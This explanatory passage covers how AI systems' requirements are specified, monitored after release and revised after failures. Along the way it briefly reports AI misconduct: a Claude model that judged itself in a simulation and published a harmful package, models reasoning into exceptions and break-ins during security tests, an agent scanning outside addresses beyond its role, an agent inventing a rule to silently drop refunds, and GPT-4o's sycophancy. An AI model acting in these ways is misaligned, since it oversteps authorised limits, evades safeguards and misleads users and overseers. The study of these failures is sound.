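Economists who study incomplete contracts ask who should have the authority to decide cases a contract does not cover. That authority usually belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report the standard result that joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose decisions not specified in the contract affect that profit most.

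In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma argue that the makers of AI agents settle this question without noticing, in scattered prompts and tool settings. They want engineers to write down the *delegated-autonomy boundary*, which covers what an agent may do, how much authority it has, who oversees it and how control returns to a person. They sort its actions into three tiers:

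| Tier | What the agent may do | Hospital discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act without review | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| Advisory | Propose an action and wait for approval | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | Never act, whatever its instructions | Sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders |

The policy also includes conditions for stopping. The discharge agent must give up control if information is still missing from the chart after two hours, and must refer a conflict to a clinician after a set number of failed attempts to resolve it. Arora and colleagues point out that whether to let an agent keep trying is a decision about requirements, and that runaway behaviour often results when nobody makes that decision.

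Under this policy, the agent with two conflicting doses may report the conflict but may not choose between them. Nobody had to foresee that conflict, because the policy classifies actions, which come in far fewer kinds than situations, and by default prohibits anything outside the agent's assigned area.

A permitted action can be harmless in most situations and dangerous in a new one. Every driverless car has to be allowed to drive forward, for example, but Waymo's cars did so beside school buses when they should have stopped. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, so Arora and colleagues want a person or a conventional program to check a chain of steps before those steps change anything.

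Human approval helps only if the person can judge the proposal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to do so in practice. A clinician who approves 50 drafts an hour without reading them has only formal authority. Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan had the authority to keep the car waiting for the school bus but gave the car the wrong answer.

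Arora and colleagues also want teams to show that they need an agent. In their second example, they reject a team's idea of using an agent to review computer code, because the steps are predictable and a simpler program would do. Choosing the simpler program may be the easiest way to reduce the number of uncovered cases, since it has fewer choices to get wrong. Their framework draws on the advice of two experienced practitioners, but nobody has yet tested whether it prevents failures.

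### Rules and judgement in written guidance

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot draw up a table like this for every workplace, but it can write general guidance and train the model to follow it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on good values and judgement rather than strict rules. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and it explains the reasons for the rules it does include.

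In its constitution, Anthropic argues that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It also worries that rules might teach a model something unintended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this is not in the person's interest, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic also acknowledges the advantages of rules, which are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate.

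Microsoft's approach puts more weight on limits. The company published a draft code for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

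The two companies largely agree about what a model should do when a safeguard blocks its task. Anthropic's constitution also says that it is much better for Claude to report that a task seems impossible than to get round a safeguard, and that Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is not real. Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless concluded that it was probably in a simulation and published its harmful package. Good written guidance is therefore not enough unless training gets the model to follow it.

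Judgement and firm rules differ more when a rule exists but does not serve its purpose. A worker with good judgement would break the vase to get equipment to trauma patients in time, but one who had to fail rather than break a rule would leave the equipment where it was. However, a model with the same freedom can talk itself into an exception it should not make, as Anthropic's own models did in the security tests. A firm rule is better when exceptions are rare and a wrong one would be disastrous, while judgement is better when exceptions are common and people can repair mistakes.

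Microsoft would rather a model fail than work around a rule, but that preference does not by itself settle a case that no rule covers. The priority on human control suggests that the hospital's agent should refer the conflicting doses to a doctor. A model with good judgement would probably do the same, though this would be harder to predict. Microsoft has not yet trained a model on the draft, so there is no evidence of how well its approach works in practice. It plans to use a revised version from 2027.

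## How are systems watched after release?

An airline can watch its refund model in several ways, each better at revealing some faults than others. In the fault described earlier, the model pays whenever a booking has a cancellation code, and a new booking system puts that code on trips that passengers cancel. The airline could see a change in the model's inputs, as the share of requests with a code rises from 40 to 50 per cent. It could also compare the codes with its record of cancelled flights, to check the environment assumption that a code means the airline cancelled the flight. The first code on a flight that left as planned would expose the fault, provided somebody had written the assumption down.

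Staff could check the requirement itself by applying the refund policy by hand to a random sample of payments. One payment in five is now wrong, so ten checks have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The accounts would show the outcome, a rise of a quarter in the number of refunds. Few of the overpaid passengers would complain.

Another kind of fault may show up only in complaints. After the new law entitled passengers to refunds for long delays, the inputs and codes looked normal. Staff who checked the model's rejections against the old policy would have approved them, so only a passenger who knew the law would have objected.

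### From a requirement to a runtime monitor

A *runtime monitor* is a check that runs alongside a system and reports when a requirement or an assumption about the environment fails. *Requirements-Aware Systems*, by Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, explains why sensors alone are not enough. If engineers understand the environment well, they can decide before release how the system should respond to each reading. Otherwise, they also need to know whether the system is still meeting its requirements. One example is a network of river sensors that switches between types of radio link as the water depth and battery charge change. The depth is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the network's data are still arriving.

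Sawyer and colleagues proposed that a running system should keep its requirements in memory, in a form that the program and its maintainers can query. A maintainer could then look up which part is responsible for a goal and which assumptions the goal depends on. They thought helping maintainers in this way might matter more than letting the software use the same information to adapt itself. They also warned that it can be hard to measure whether a system meets a requirement. For example, a company can time each web service it uses, but it is much harder to measure the overall quality of a product that combines several.

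*Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to write such checks. An *awareness requirement* is a requirement about how often another requirement or an assumption succeeds or fails. The paper's example is a system for dispatching ambulances, which searches a database of calls to check whether someone has already reported the same emergency. The awareness requirement is that this search should succeed 95 per cent of the time over one-week periods.

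To turn this into a monitor, programmers add signals to the dispatch software. Each search sends a signal when it starts and another when it ends, and a third that reports success, failure or cancellation. The monitor starts a new count every week and checks that

successes / (successes + failures) > 0.95

If 400 searches finish in a week and 15 fail, the ratio is 0.9625 and the requirement holds. If 25 fail, the ratio is 0.9375 and the monitor reports a violation. The same method can check other kinds of condition:

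| What the monitor checks | Example from the ambulance system |
|---|---|
| An assumption | The communications networks work for 99% of emergency calls |
| A time limit | Operators decide within 5 minutes whether a call is a duplicate |
| Two targets together | 60% of ambulances arrive within 10 minutes and 80% within 15 |
| A trend | The success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances does not fall two months in a row |
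| Another monitor's results | The weekly search requirement holds at least 75% of the time over a month |

A single bad week may be due to chance, so it helps to check another monitor's results. If the search really succeeds 96 per cent of the time and runs 100 times a week, its weekly success rate would fall below 95 per cent about one week in five. With 10,000 searches a week, this would almost never happen.

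Souza and colleagues tested their monitors on scenarios in which they knew whether each requirement held, and the monitors gave the right result every time. Recording the signals added at most 5 per cent to the system's workload, and typically less than 1 per cent. The tests show that the monitors apply their rules correctly in prepared scenarios, but not that monitoring would improve a real ambulance service.

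The formula for the database search also leaves out cancelled searches, which count as neither successes nor failures. If the database became so slow that operators cancelled most searches, the ratio could stay close to 100 per cent. A time limit would catch this, but only if somebody thought to add one.

Learned systems have a more serious problem, because this kind of monitor relies on the software to report its own failures. A database search can usually detect that it has failed, but a pedestrian detector that misses a child doesn't register an error. The key-value store that kept no values would have reported success on every test. Monitors for such systems need independent evidence, such as from a second sensor or a person who rechecks a sample.

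People also have to choose the thresholds. Souza and colleagues suggest starting with a phrase such as "high success rate" and setting the number later, since "high" might mean 80 per cent for one goal and 99.99 per cent for another.

### A drift test, step by step

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the right answers for those data. A common test compares recent inputs with a reference sample. The airline could run one as follows:

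1. Choose something to measure and a reference sample. The airline chooses the share of requests with a cancellation code, which was 400 out of 1,000 in the training records.
2. Collect recent data. Of the latest 1,000 requests, 500 have a code, so the share has risen by 0.10.
3. Work out how large a difference chance would typically produce if nothing had changed. Together, the two samples have 900 codes in 2,000 requests, a share of 0.45. The typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022.
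4. Divide the observed difference by the standard error. The result is about 4.5.
5. Compare this with a threshold. If nothing has changed, chance produces a result beyond 1.96 in either direction in about 5 per cent of tests, and beyond 3 in about 0.3 per cent. A result of 4.5 is past both, so the test raises an alarm.

If the airline had used only 100 recent requests, 50 of them with a code, the result would have been 1.94, just below the lower threshold. A smaller sample gives an answer sooner but is more likely to miss a real change.

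Teams that run many tests need a higher threshold. If the airline tested 100 quantities every week with a threshold of 1.96, it would average about five false alarms a week. A threshold of 3 would reduce this to about one a month.

When an alarm is real, someone still has to find out what caused it. After a week of storms, half the requests might come from passengers whose flights the airline had cancelled. The test would again give 4.5, even if the model was deciding every case correctly. The test would also miss the new refund law, because the law changed the right answers but not the requests. Someone who knows the current law would have to recheck a sample of decisions every week to catch that change. The airline could then run the same test on the share of decisions that were wrong.

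### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. If the runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance p of failing, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely the record becomes. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

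If a system completes n runs without failing, a team can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a team needs about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one fails.

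A large fleet can build up such numbers quickly. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so if each mile counted as a run, they would have reached three million runs in under two weeks. But the miles are not independent, because many cars drive the same streets in the same weather, and a single power cut can affect hundreds of them at once. Miles driven in sunshine are also poor evidence of how the cars will drive in fog.

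The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without an alarm is 6/n instead of 3/n.

The count also has to restart when the system changes. The fault that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses came with a software update, so no number of fault-free miles before the update could have ruled it out. Engineers may have good reasons to think that a small update leaves most of the system's behaviour unchanged, but those reasons come from their knowledge of the design, not from the count. A company that handles 100,000 requests a day and updates its model every two weeks gets at most 1.4 million runs from each version, which is too few to show by counting alone that the current version fails less than once in a million.

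### Releasing in stages

Because testing before release cannot rule out rare failures, many companies introduce a new version gradually. They may begin with *shadow mode*, in which the new version receives real inputs while the old one still makes the decisions. This works well for a refund model but less well for an agent, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

The company might then give the new version to 1 per cent of users, 10 per cent, then everyone, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. It can use the 3/n rule to help decide how long each stage should last. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 30,000 requests, so to catch such faults the company should wait for at least that many requests before moving to the next stage.

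A small-scale release does not reveal faults that appear only at large scale. If Waymo's fleet had been a tenth as large during the San Francisco power cut, it would have sent far fewer requests for help and probably received prompt answers. Timing also matters, since cars tested only in July will meet few school buses.

### Reading the logs

A program cannot easily count the successes and failures of a general-purpose assistant, so developers also study logs of its conversations and actions. Typically, automated classifiers scan the logs for misuse or bad behaviour, and people read some of the cases they flag. People could not check enough logs alone. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Automated searches are much faster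 but can miss problems, as when Anthropic's AI agent overlooked the runs that contained its fourth incident.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined the state of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

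- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a steady service
- how people and the system interact
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and other rules
- whether its wider effects are good for people

This official guidance mainly describes the problems. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. Some were also unsure what to do when monitoring turned up something unusual. Interaction between people and systems made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected it. It matters because people can give a system wrong information, as a Waymo remote assistant did by telling a car that a school bus had no active signals.

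Privacy limits what people can learn from logs. A log detailed enough to explain a failure may also identify the user, even without a name, through the times and details of an agent's actions. The law may require consent before a company shares logs that contain personal data, and the company's contracts with business customers may also prevent sharing. Some tools, such as Clio, protect users by reporting only general patterns across many conversations, but this hides detail. For example, a report that left out every pattern involving fewer than 50 people would omit a fault that had harmed ten.

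Information is also divided among companies. A developer may not know how people use its model in another company's product unless that company tells it. The other company usually cannot inspect the model or its training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without that access failed, and a business that rents a model has similarly limited access.

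The NIST study is good evidence that many of the people responsible for monitoring had no reliable way to tell whether their methods worked. It does not measure the share of failures that monitors catch, and some tools have probably improved since the workshops.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

If one company reports a failure, others can check their own systems for it. Rao and colleagues found that this sharing was still poorly organised. Each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria, and workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they may miss a failure that no journalist hears about.

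The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after release according to a written plan (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). According to Recital 155, monitoring should help providers improve their systems and correct faults in time. Where relevant, providers should also examine how a system interacts with other AI systems. They are not supposed to monitor sensitive operational data from police and other law enforcement bodies, so they may learn less about how their systems perform there.

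The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, so these have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* notes that this brought the duties forward for AI in regulated products.

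The duties may have little effect yet. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, as the outline on the European Commission's *Article 72* page shows. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells recruitment software today could therefore argue that Article 72 does not yet bind it, and a court might agree.

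Providers are still waiting for some official guidance. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template. It has issued draft guidance on incident reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

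A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it usually reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. A separate code of practice covers the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign it agree to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the Act.

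Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours. Both laws address severe harm from the most advanced models, so neither would require an airline to report that its refund model had paid the wrong passengers.

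### A requirement that nobody has stated

A duty to report incidents is of little use until somebody recognises an incident. Runtime monitors help only when someone has written down what to check. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that teams state their important assumptions, monitor them and keep a record of each version, because assumptions can become false. In their example, a program runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. A check on available memory would catch this. But nobody would have set up a monitor to check that a key-value store was storing its values, because the requirement seemed too obvious to state.

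A reviewer found that fault because the store was surprisingly fast. A monitor can partly imitate this by flagging any unusually large change, including an improvement, without a rule about which changes are acceptable. It could have alerted a manager to an agent's first four-figure refund. The manager would still have had to decide whether the refund was a mistake, and most unusual cases would probably be harmless.

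Some unacceptable behaviour does not look unusual to a monitor. Someone who understands what the system is for can look for it by reading a random sample of cases, including ones that no monitor has flagged. A sample of 300 cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1 per cent of cases, but only a 3 per cent chance if the fault affects one case in 10,000. Even when the sample includes an example, the reader may not recognise it as a fault.

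Complaints can reveal an unstated requirement because people object to whatever bothers them, whether or not a developer has listed it. But people can complain only if they know something has gone wrong. For example, the organisations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its models had not noticed them.

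## How are requirements and behaviour revised after a failure?

When an airline learns that its refund model has wrongly decided a request, it has to work out what to repair. The model may have broken a sound policy. The policy may be out of date, as it was after the new law on long delays. Or the model may depend on an assumption that is no longer true, for example that a cancellation code always means the airline cancelled the flight. A wrong diagnosis can make the repair useless. If the law has changed, for instance, retraining the model on last year's decisions would only teach it the old law.

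Krentsel and colleagues pair each diagnosis with a repair. The table applies their scheme to the refund model.

| Diagnosis | Example | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system breaks a written requirement in conditions its designers assumed | The model rejects a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled, although the booking has the usual code | Correct the model and add a test for this fault |
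| The requirements allow something that people reject | The policy still denies refunds for long delays | Rewrite the policy and test for the new rule |
| The world differs from the assumptions | The new booking system puts the code on trips that passengers cancel | Correct the assumption and whatever relied on it, including tests and monitors |

In the first case the test is also flawed, because it accepted a model that broke the policy. A failure can also have several causes, as the key-value store's failure did.

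Diagnosing a failure depends on having a record of what the system did. Users of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent divides a search among several others, complained that it missed easy-to-find information. Its developers could not tell whether the agents were writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into faulty tools. They found the causes only after adding a trace of each run (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*).

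### The assurance–revision loop

A developer or coding agent normally changes a program until it passes its tests. Throughout this process, the requirements, the assumptions and the tests stay fixed, so the process cannot correct mistakes in them. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose a second loop around the first, the *assurance–revision loop*. It starts whenever new evidence seriously weakens confidence in the system, before or after release:

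1. Save the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour, including the conditions in which it happened.
2. Decide whether to change the program, the requirements, the assumptions, the tests or the safeguards around the system.
3. Make those changes.
4. Run the ordinary development loop again, so that the program has to pass under the revised requirements, assumptions and tests.
5. Release the result gradually, with limits on how many people it can affect, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

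For the key-value store, the team would add a requirement that the store keep whatever clients put in, and test it with unpredictable values. The team might also install a monitor that compares each value the store returns with what the client wrote. It would then release the new version to a small group of users first.

Adding AI reviewers does not replace the process of revising requirements and behaviour after a failure. Reviewers who work from the same requirements and assumptions may all miss the same omission, however carefully they read the code. The missing information has to come from people who know what they want or from observing the system in use.

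Krentsel and colleagues also want teams to record each repair as a *lesson*, a rule that links a class of failures to a fix. Each lesson has an owner, a stated scope and conditions that trigger a review. For example, a team that doubles the time its program waits for a slow web service should drop that lesson once the service is repaired, and should never apply it to a program that has to respond quickly. Such a collection is hard to keep in order. The rules that specialists wrote for expert systems in earlier decades became inconsistent and expensive to maintain, and AI agents can now propose lessons faster than people can check them.

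The loop draws on established practice in security and software operations, but Krentsel and colleagues have not tested whether teams that follow it have fewer failures.

### Repairing an automated brake

Bennaceur and colleagues applied a similar loop, called REAL, to their automated braking system. A failure shows that the argument D, S ⊨ R does not hold in some situation. Engineers can then change the system to meet the same requirements, revise the requirements, or state more exactly the conditions under which the system must meet them.

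In the driving simulator, a program assembled scenes from a list of permitted people, surroundings and behaviours. It favoured scenes in which the car hit someone, braked late or braked for no reason. The researchers set aside failures outside the intended conditions, such as those in extreme fog, but kept failures in 50 per cent fog because a car could plausibly meet it on the road.

The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It was better with adults, but sometimes reacted late to bright clothing or in fog. The researchers then tried several repairs:

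| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger vision model | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but it took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
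| Further training on 50 labelled failures | The detector's confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog continued |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its extra processing time. That explanation is doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The delay could change the outcome only in very close cases, unless it built up over many images.

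The cautious braking left the detector unchanged. The detector was still uncertain about children, but the car now slowed down in response to that uncertainty. This probably causes more unnecessary braking. An earlier repair, which changed the model and its confidence thresholds, had already reduced the number of missed children but increased unnecessary braking. Bennaceur and colleagues leave measurements of how sharply the car brakes for later work.

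Finally, they revised the written requirements and assumptions. They set limits on visibility, stated how fast and how confident the detector had to be, and specified how strongly the car should brake at each level of confidence. These revisions need care, because a team can stop any failure from counting as one by excluding the conditions in which it occurred. Excluding fog protects pedestrians only if the car can recognise fog and stop driving in it.

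Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the loop of repairs eventually converges on a system that meets all its requirements. A repair can expose situations nobody had seen before, and a revised requirement can change the range of conditions the system must handle. A fix for one requirement can also break another, as the thresholds did with the requirement for smooth driving. The situations a car can meet may also be endless, so nobody can check them all.

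The results come from one simulated system with one learned component. The 8 per cent figure comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent. The original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest was the same size, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The 1,000 training examples came from the same simulator as the tests, which may have made the improvement larger than it would be on a real street. No pedestrians, drivers or regulators took part, so the study does not show how people would choose between a car that brakes too often and one that sometimes brakes too late.

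### Requirements that teams find by watching an agent fail

Teams that build AI agents often discover requirements in a similar way. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people involved in this work in Europe, Canada and the United States. From the interviews they derived a theory, Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), which describes a cycle in which a team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds a version, evaluates how it behaves, and revises the requirements.

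One agent was assigned to analyse computer logs. Its instructions gave it the role of an analyst, which it took so literally that it began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. The interviewee proposed thoroughly rewriting the instructions. Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that the agent not sound confident without grounds, and the product manager delayed the release.

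Changes to requirements are easy to overlook when they are made in the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions. The prompt states what the agent must do and is also part of the program that makes the agent do it. One interviewee saw writing the prompt as a decision about requirements, while another called it a technical tweak. A developer who sees it as a tweak might change a requirement without consulting anyone responsible for it. Cannavale and colleagues advise teams to keep every version of a prompt, review it with the people concerned and record which decisions led to which wording.

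An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so the teams gradually replaced fixed specifications with descriptions of acceptable behaviour across many runs. One interviewee thought that defining requirements should be the same as defining the evaluation criteria. This is practical, but if the tests are the only record of what people want, a reviewer has nothing to compare them with. A plain sentence saying that the key-value store must keep its clients' data would have given a reviewer grounds to reject it.

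The study relies on people's accounts of their own work. The researchers did not watch the teams or inspect their prompts, although six interviewees later confirmed that the theory matched their experience. The theory does not fit every project, since one interviewee described a small, well-defined job in which the first requirements were nearly right. Even so, there is little other research on the subject. When Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers on engineering AI agents, requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions and testing for the largest.

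### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on the cause, and also on how quickly people need protection. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Change | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions | The model can do what people want, but its instructions leave it out | The model may not follow the new text reliably |
| Retrain the model | It has learned the wrong rule, and good examples exist | Other behaviour can change as well |
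| Add a safeguard outside the model | A separate program can recognise the danger | It may block useful actions and miss other dangers |
| Narrow the conditions of use | Failures occur in conditions that the system can recognise | People lose the service in those conditions |
| Return to an earlier version | The failure arrived with an update | Earlier faults come back, and the cause remains |

Returning to an earlier version, or *rollback*, would not have helped the airline after the law changed, because the earlier version also followed the old law. Rollback also cannot undo what a system has already done, such as sending money to the wrong passengers. Switching versions is awkward with agents because an update can arrive while an agent is halfway through a task. The developers of Claude Research kept both the old and new versions running and moved users across gradually.

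OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model tried to please users in ways that validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

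The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is plausible, since people may well give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

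Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). But the release process had no test that specifically measured it. OpenAI's assumptions about how people used the model were also out of date. The company said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

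The rollback removed the faulty version but did not change the release process that had approved it. OpenAI therefore began adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good and the evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement.

### Changes approved in advance

OpenAI could replace its model within days because it did not need anyone's permission. Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers who want to keep retraining their software. A *predetermined change control plan* allows the FDA to approve specified changes in advance, as part of its decision on the device.

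The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and how the company will update the device and inform its users. It also sets in advance the results that a new version must achieve.

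Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the model on new images from the same kinds of patients and machines, or to accept images from another make of machine. The plan might also cover a version of the software for a particular group of patients within the population the FDA originally approved it for, once the company has enough data on that group. But the company could not use the plan to make the software detect lung cancer, because changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

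The company also cannot lower the pass mark if a retrained version falls short. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), summarising the August 2025 version of the guidance, explains that a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods and criteria. Revising the plan generally needs one too. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law on medical devices.

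The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set clear limits on these updates. Healthcare Dive reports that by November 2024 the agency had authorised change control plans for several types of device, but no device that adapts on its own.

These plans work well for uncertainties that the maker can foresee, such as how much a model will improve with another year of images. They help little with a failure that nobody foresaw, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and nobody can specify the repair for an unknown fault. An update like OpenAI's could also pass every test in a plan if none of them measured the behaviour that got worse.

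### Who may change a requirement

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer may change the model within agreed limits but needs the FDA's approval to change the limits themselves. Most AI agents have no such arrangement. In Cannavale and colleagues' interviews, the client or management usually made the final decision. One developer complained that managers sometimes handed down ideas that made no sense. Interviewees who commented on the finished theory added that legal requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, could override a team's decisions before it had tested the agent.

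The approval of clients or users is not always enough. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, but a thumbs-up records only what someone enjoyed at that moment. The same person might object if told how the model affects impulsive or angry users. Users also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. As Khlaaf's objection to alignment implies, the people a system affects may not be its users.

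An agent can change a requirement without anyone's authority. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. The rule may sound sensible, but it could drop a valid request when two family members send nearly identical ones for separate tickets. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as a form of hallucination, because the agent acts on a requirement that nobody gave it.

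Some revisions are safe to leave to the system. Ali, Dalpiaz and colleagues, in *Requirements Evolution*, describe a shopping centre that wants customers to head for the cash desks shortly before closing time. Its software notifies them and then guides them, either with a map on their device or with spoken directions. The designers assumed that both methods would work equally well. The software records how often each one succeeds in the conditions meant for it:

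success rate = times it worked / times it was used in those conditions

If the map works in 80 of 100 cases and the spoken directions in 60 of 100, the software may start to choose the map more often without human approval. But customers may receive the notice, understand the route and still keep shopping. In that case the designers were wrong to assume that informed customers will leave, and changing the method of guidance will not fix the problem. The software reports it, and the designers decide what to do, perhaps adding a reminder or a loudspeaker announcement.

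This division is sensible, but even choosing between methods depends on a good measure of success. Ali and colleagues warn that a customer may look closely at an advertised product without becoming interested in it. A system that ranked its advertisements by such looks could keep improving on the wrong measure, as GPT-4o may have done with users' ratings.

A strong reason not to let a system decide for itself what counts as success is that it could then pass any test by weakening the requirement. The key-value store could have dropped the requirement to store values, and a car could declare every difficult street outside its operational design domain. But a system may be the first to encounter evidence that a requirement is out of date, and the people with the authority to change it are busy. Krentsel and colleagues propose that agents gather the evidence and suggest revisions, while people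 keep control of consequential decisions and delegate routine ones within set limits. If nobody is available, the agent should take only actions that someone can reverse later.

Human control can become a formality if people see only what the agent selects. People who handle only the rare, difficult cases may also lose the practice they need to judge them well. As one remedy, Krentsel and colleagues suggest showing people the counterexamples first and revealing the agent's recommendation only after they have made their own judgement. At the airline, a manager would read the delayed passenger's request and decide whether she deserved a refund before learning that the agent had recommended changing the policy.

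## Does misalignment grow as deployment widens?

A company can repair its system after every failure and still see more failures each year, because it keeps giving the system more to do. People who say that misalignment is growing may mean that a larger share of a system's decisions go against what people want, that the number of such decisions is rising, or that each one does more harm. Any of these can be true without the others.

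Suppose an assistant makes 1 million decisions a month, and 1 per cent of them fall in situations nobody anticipated. It mishandles 5 per cent of those. A year later, a better version makes ten times as many decisions.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Unanticipated (1%) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those mishandled | 5% | 1% |
| Misaligned acts a month | 500 | 1,000 |

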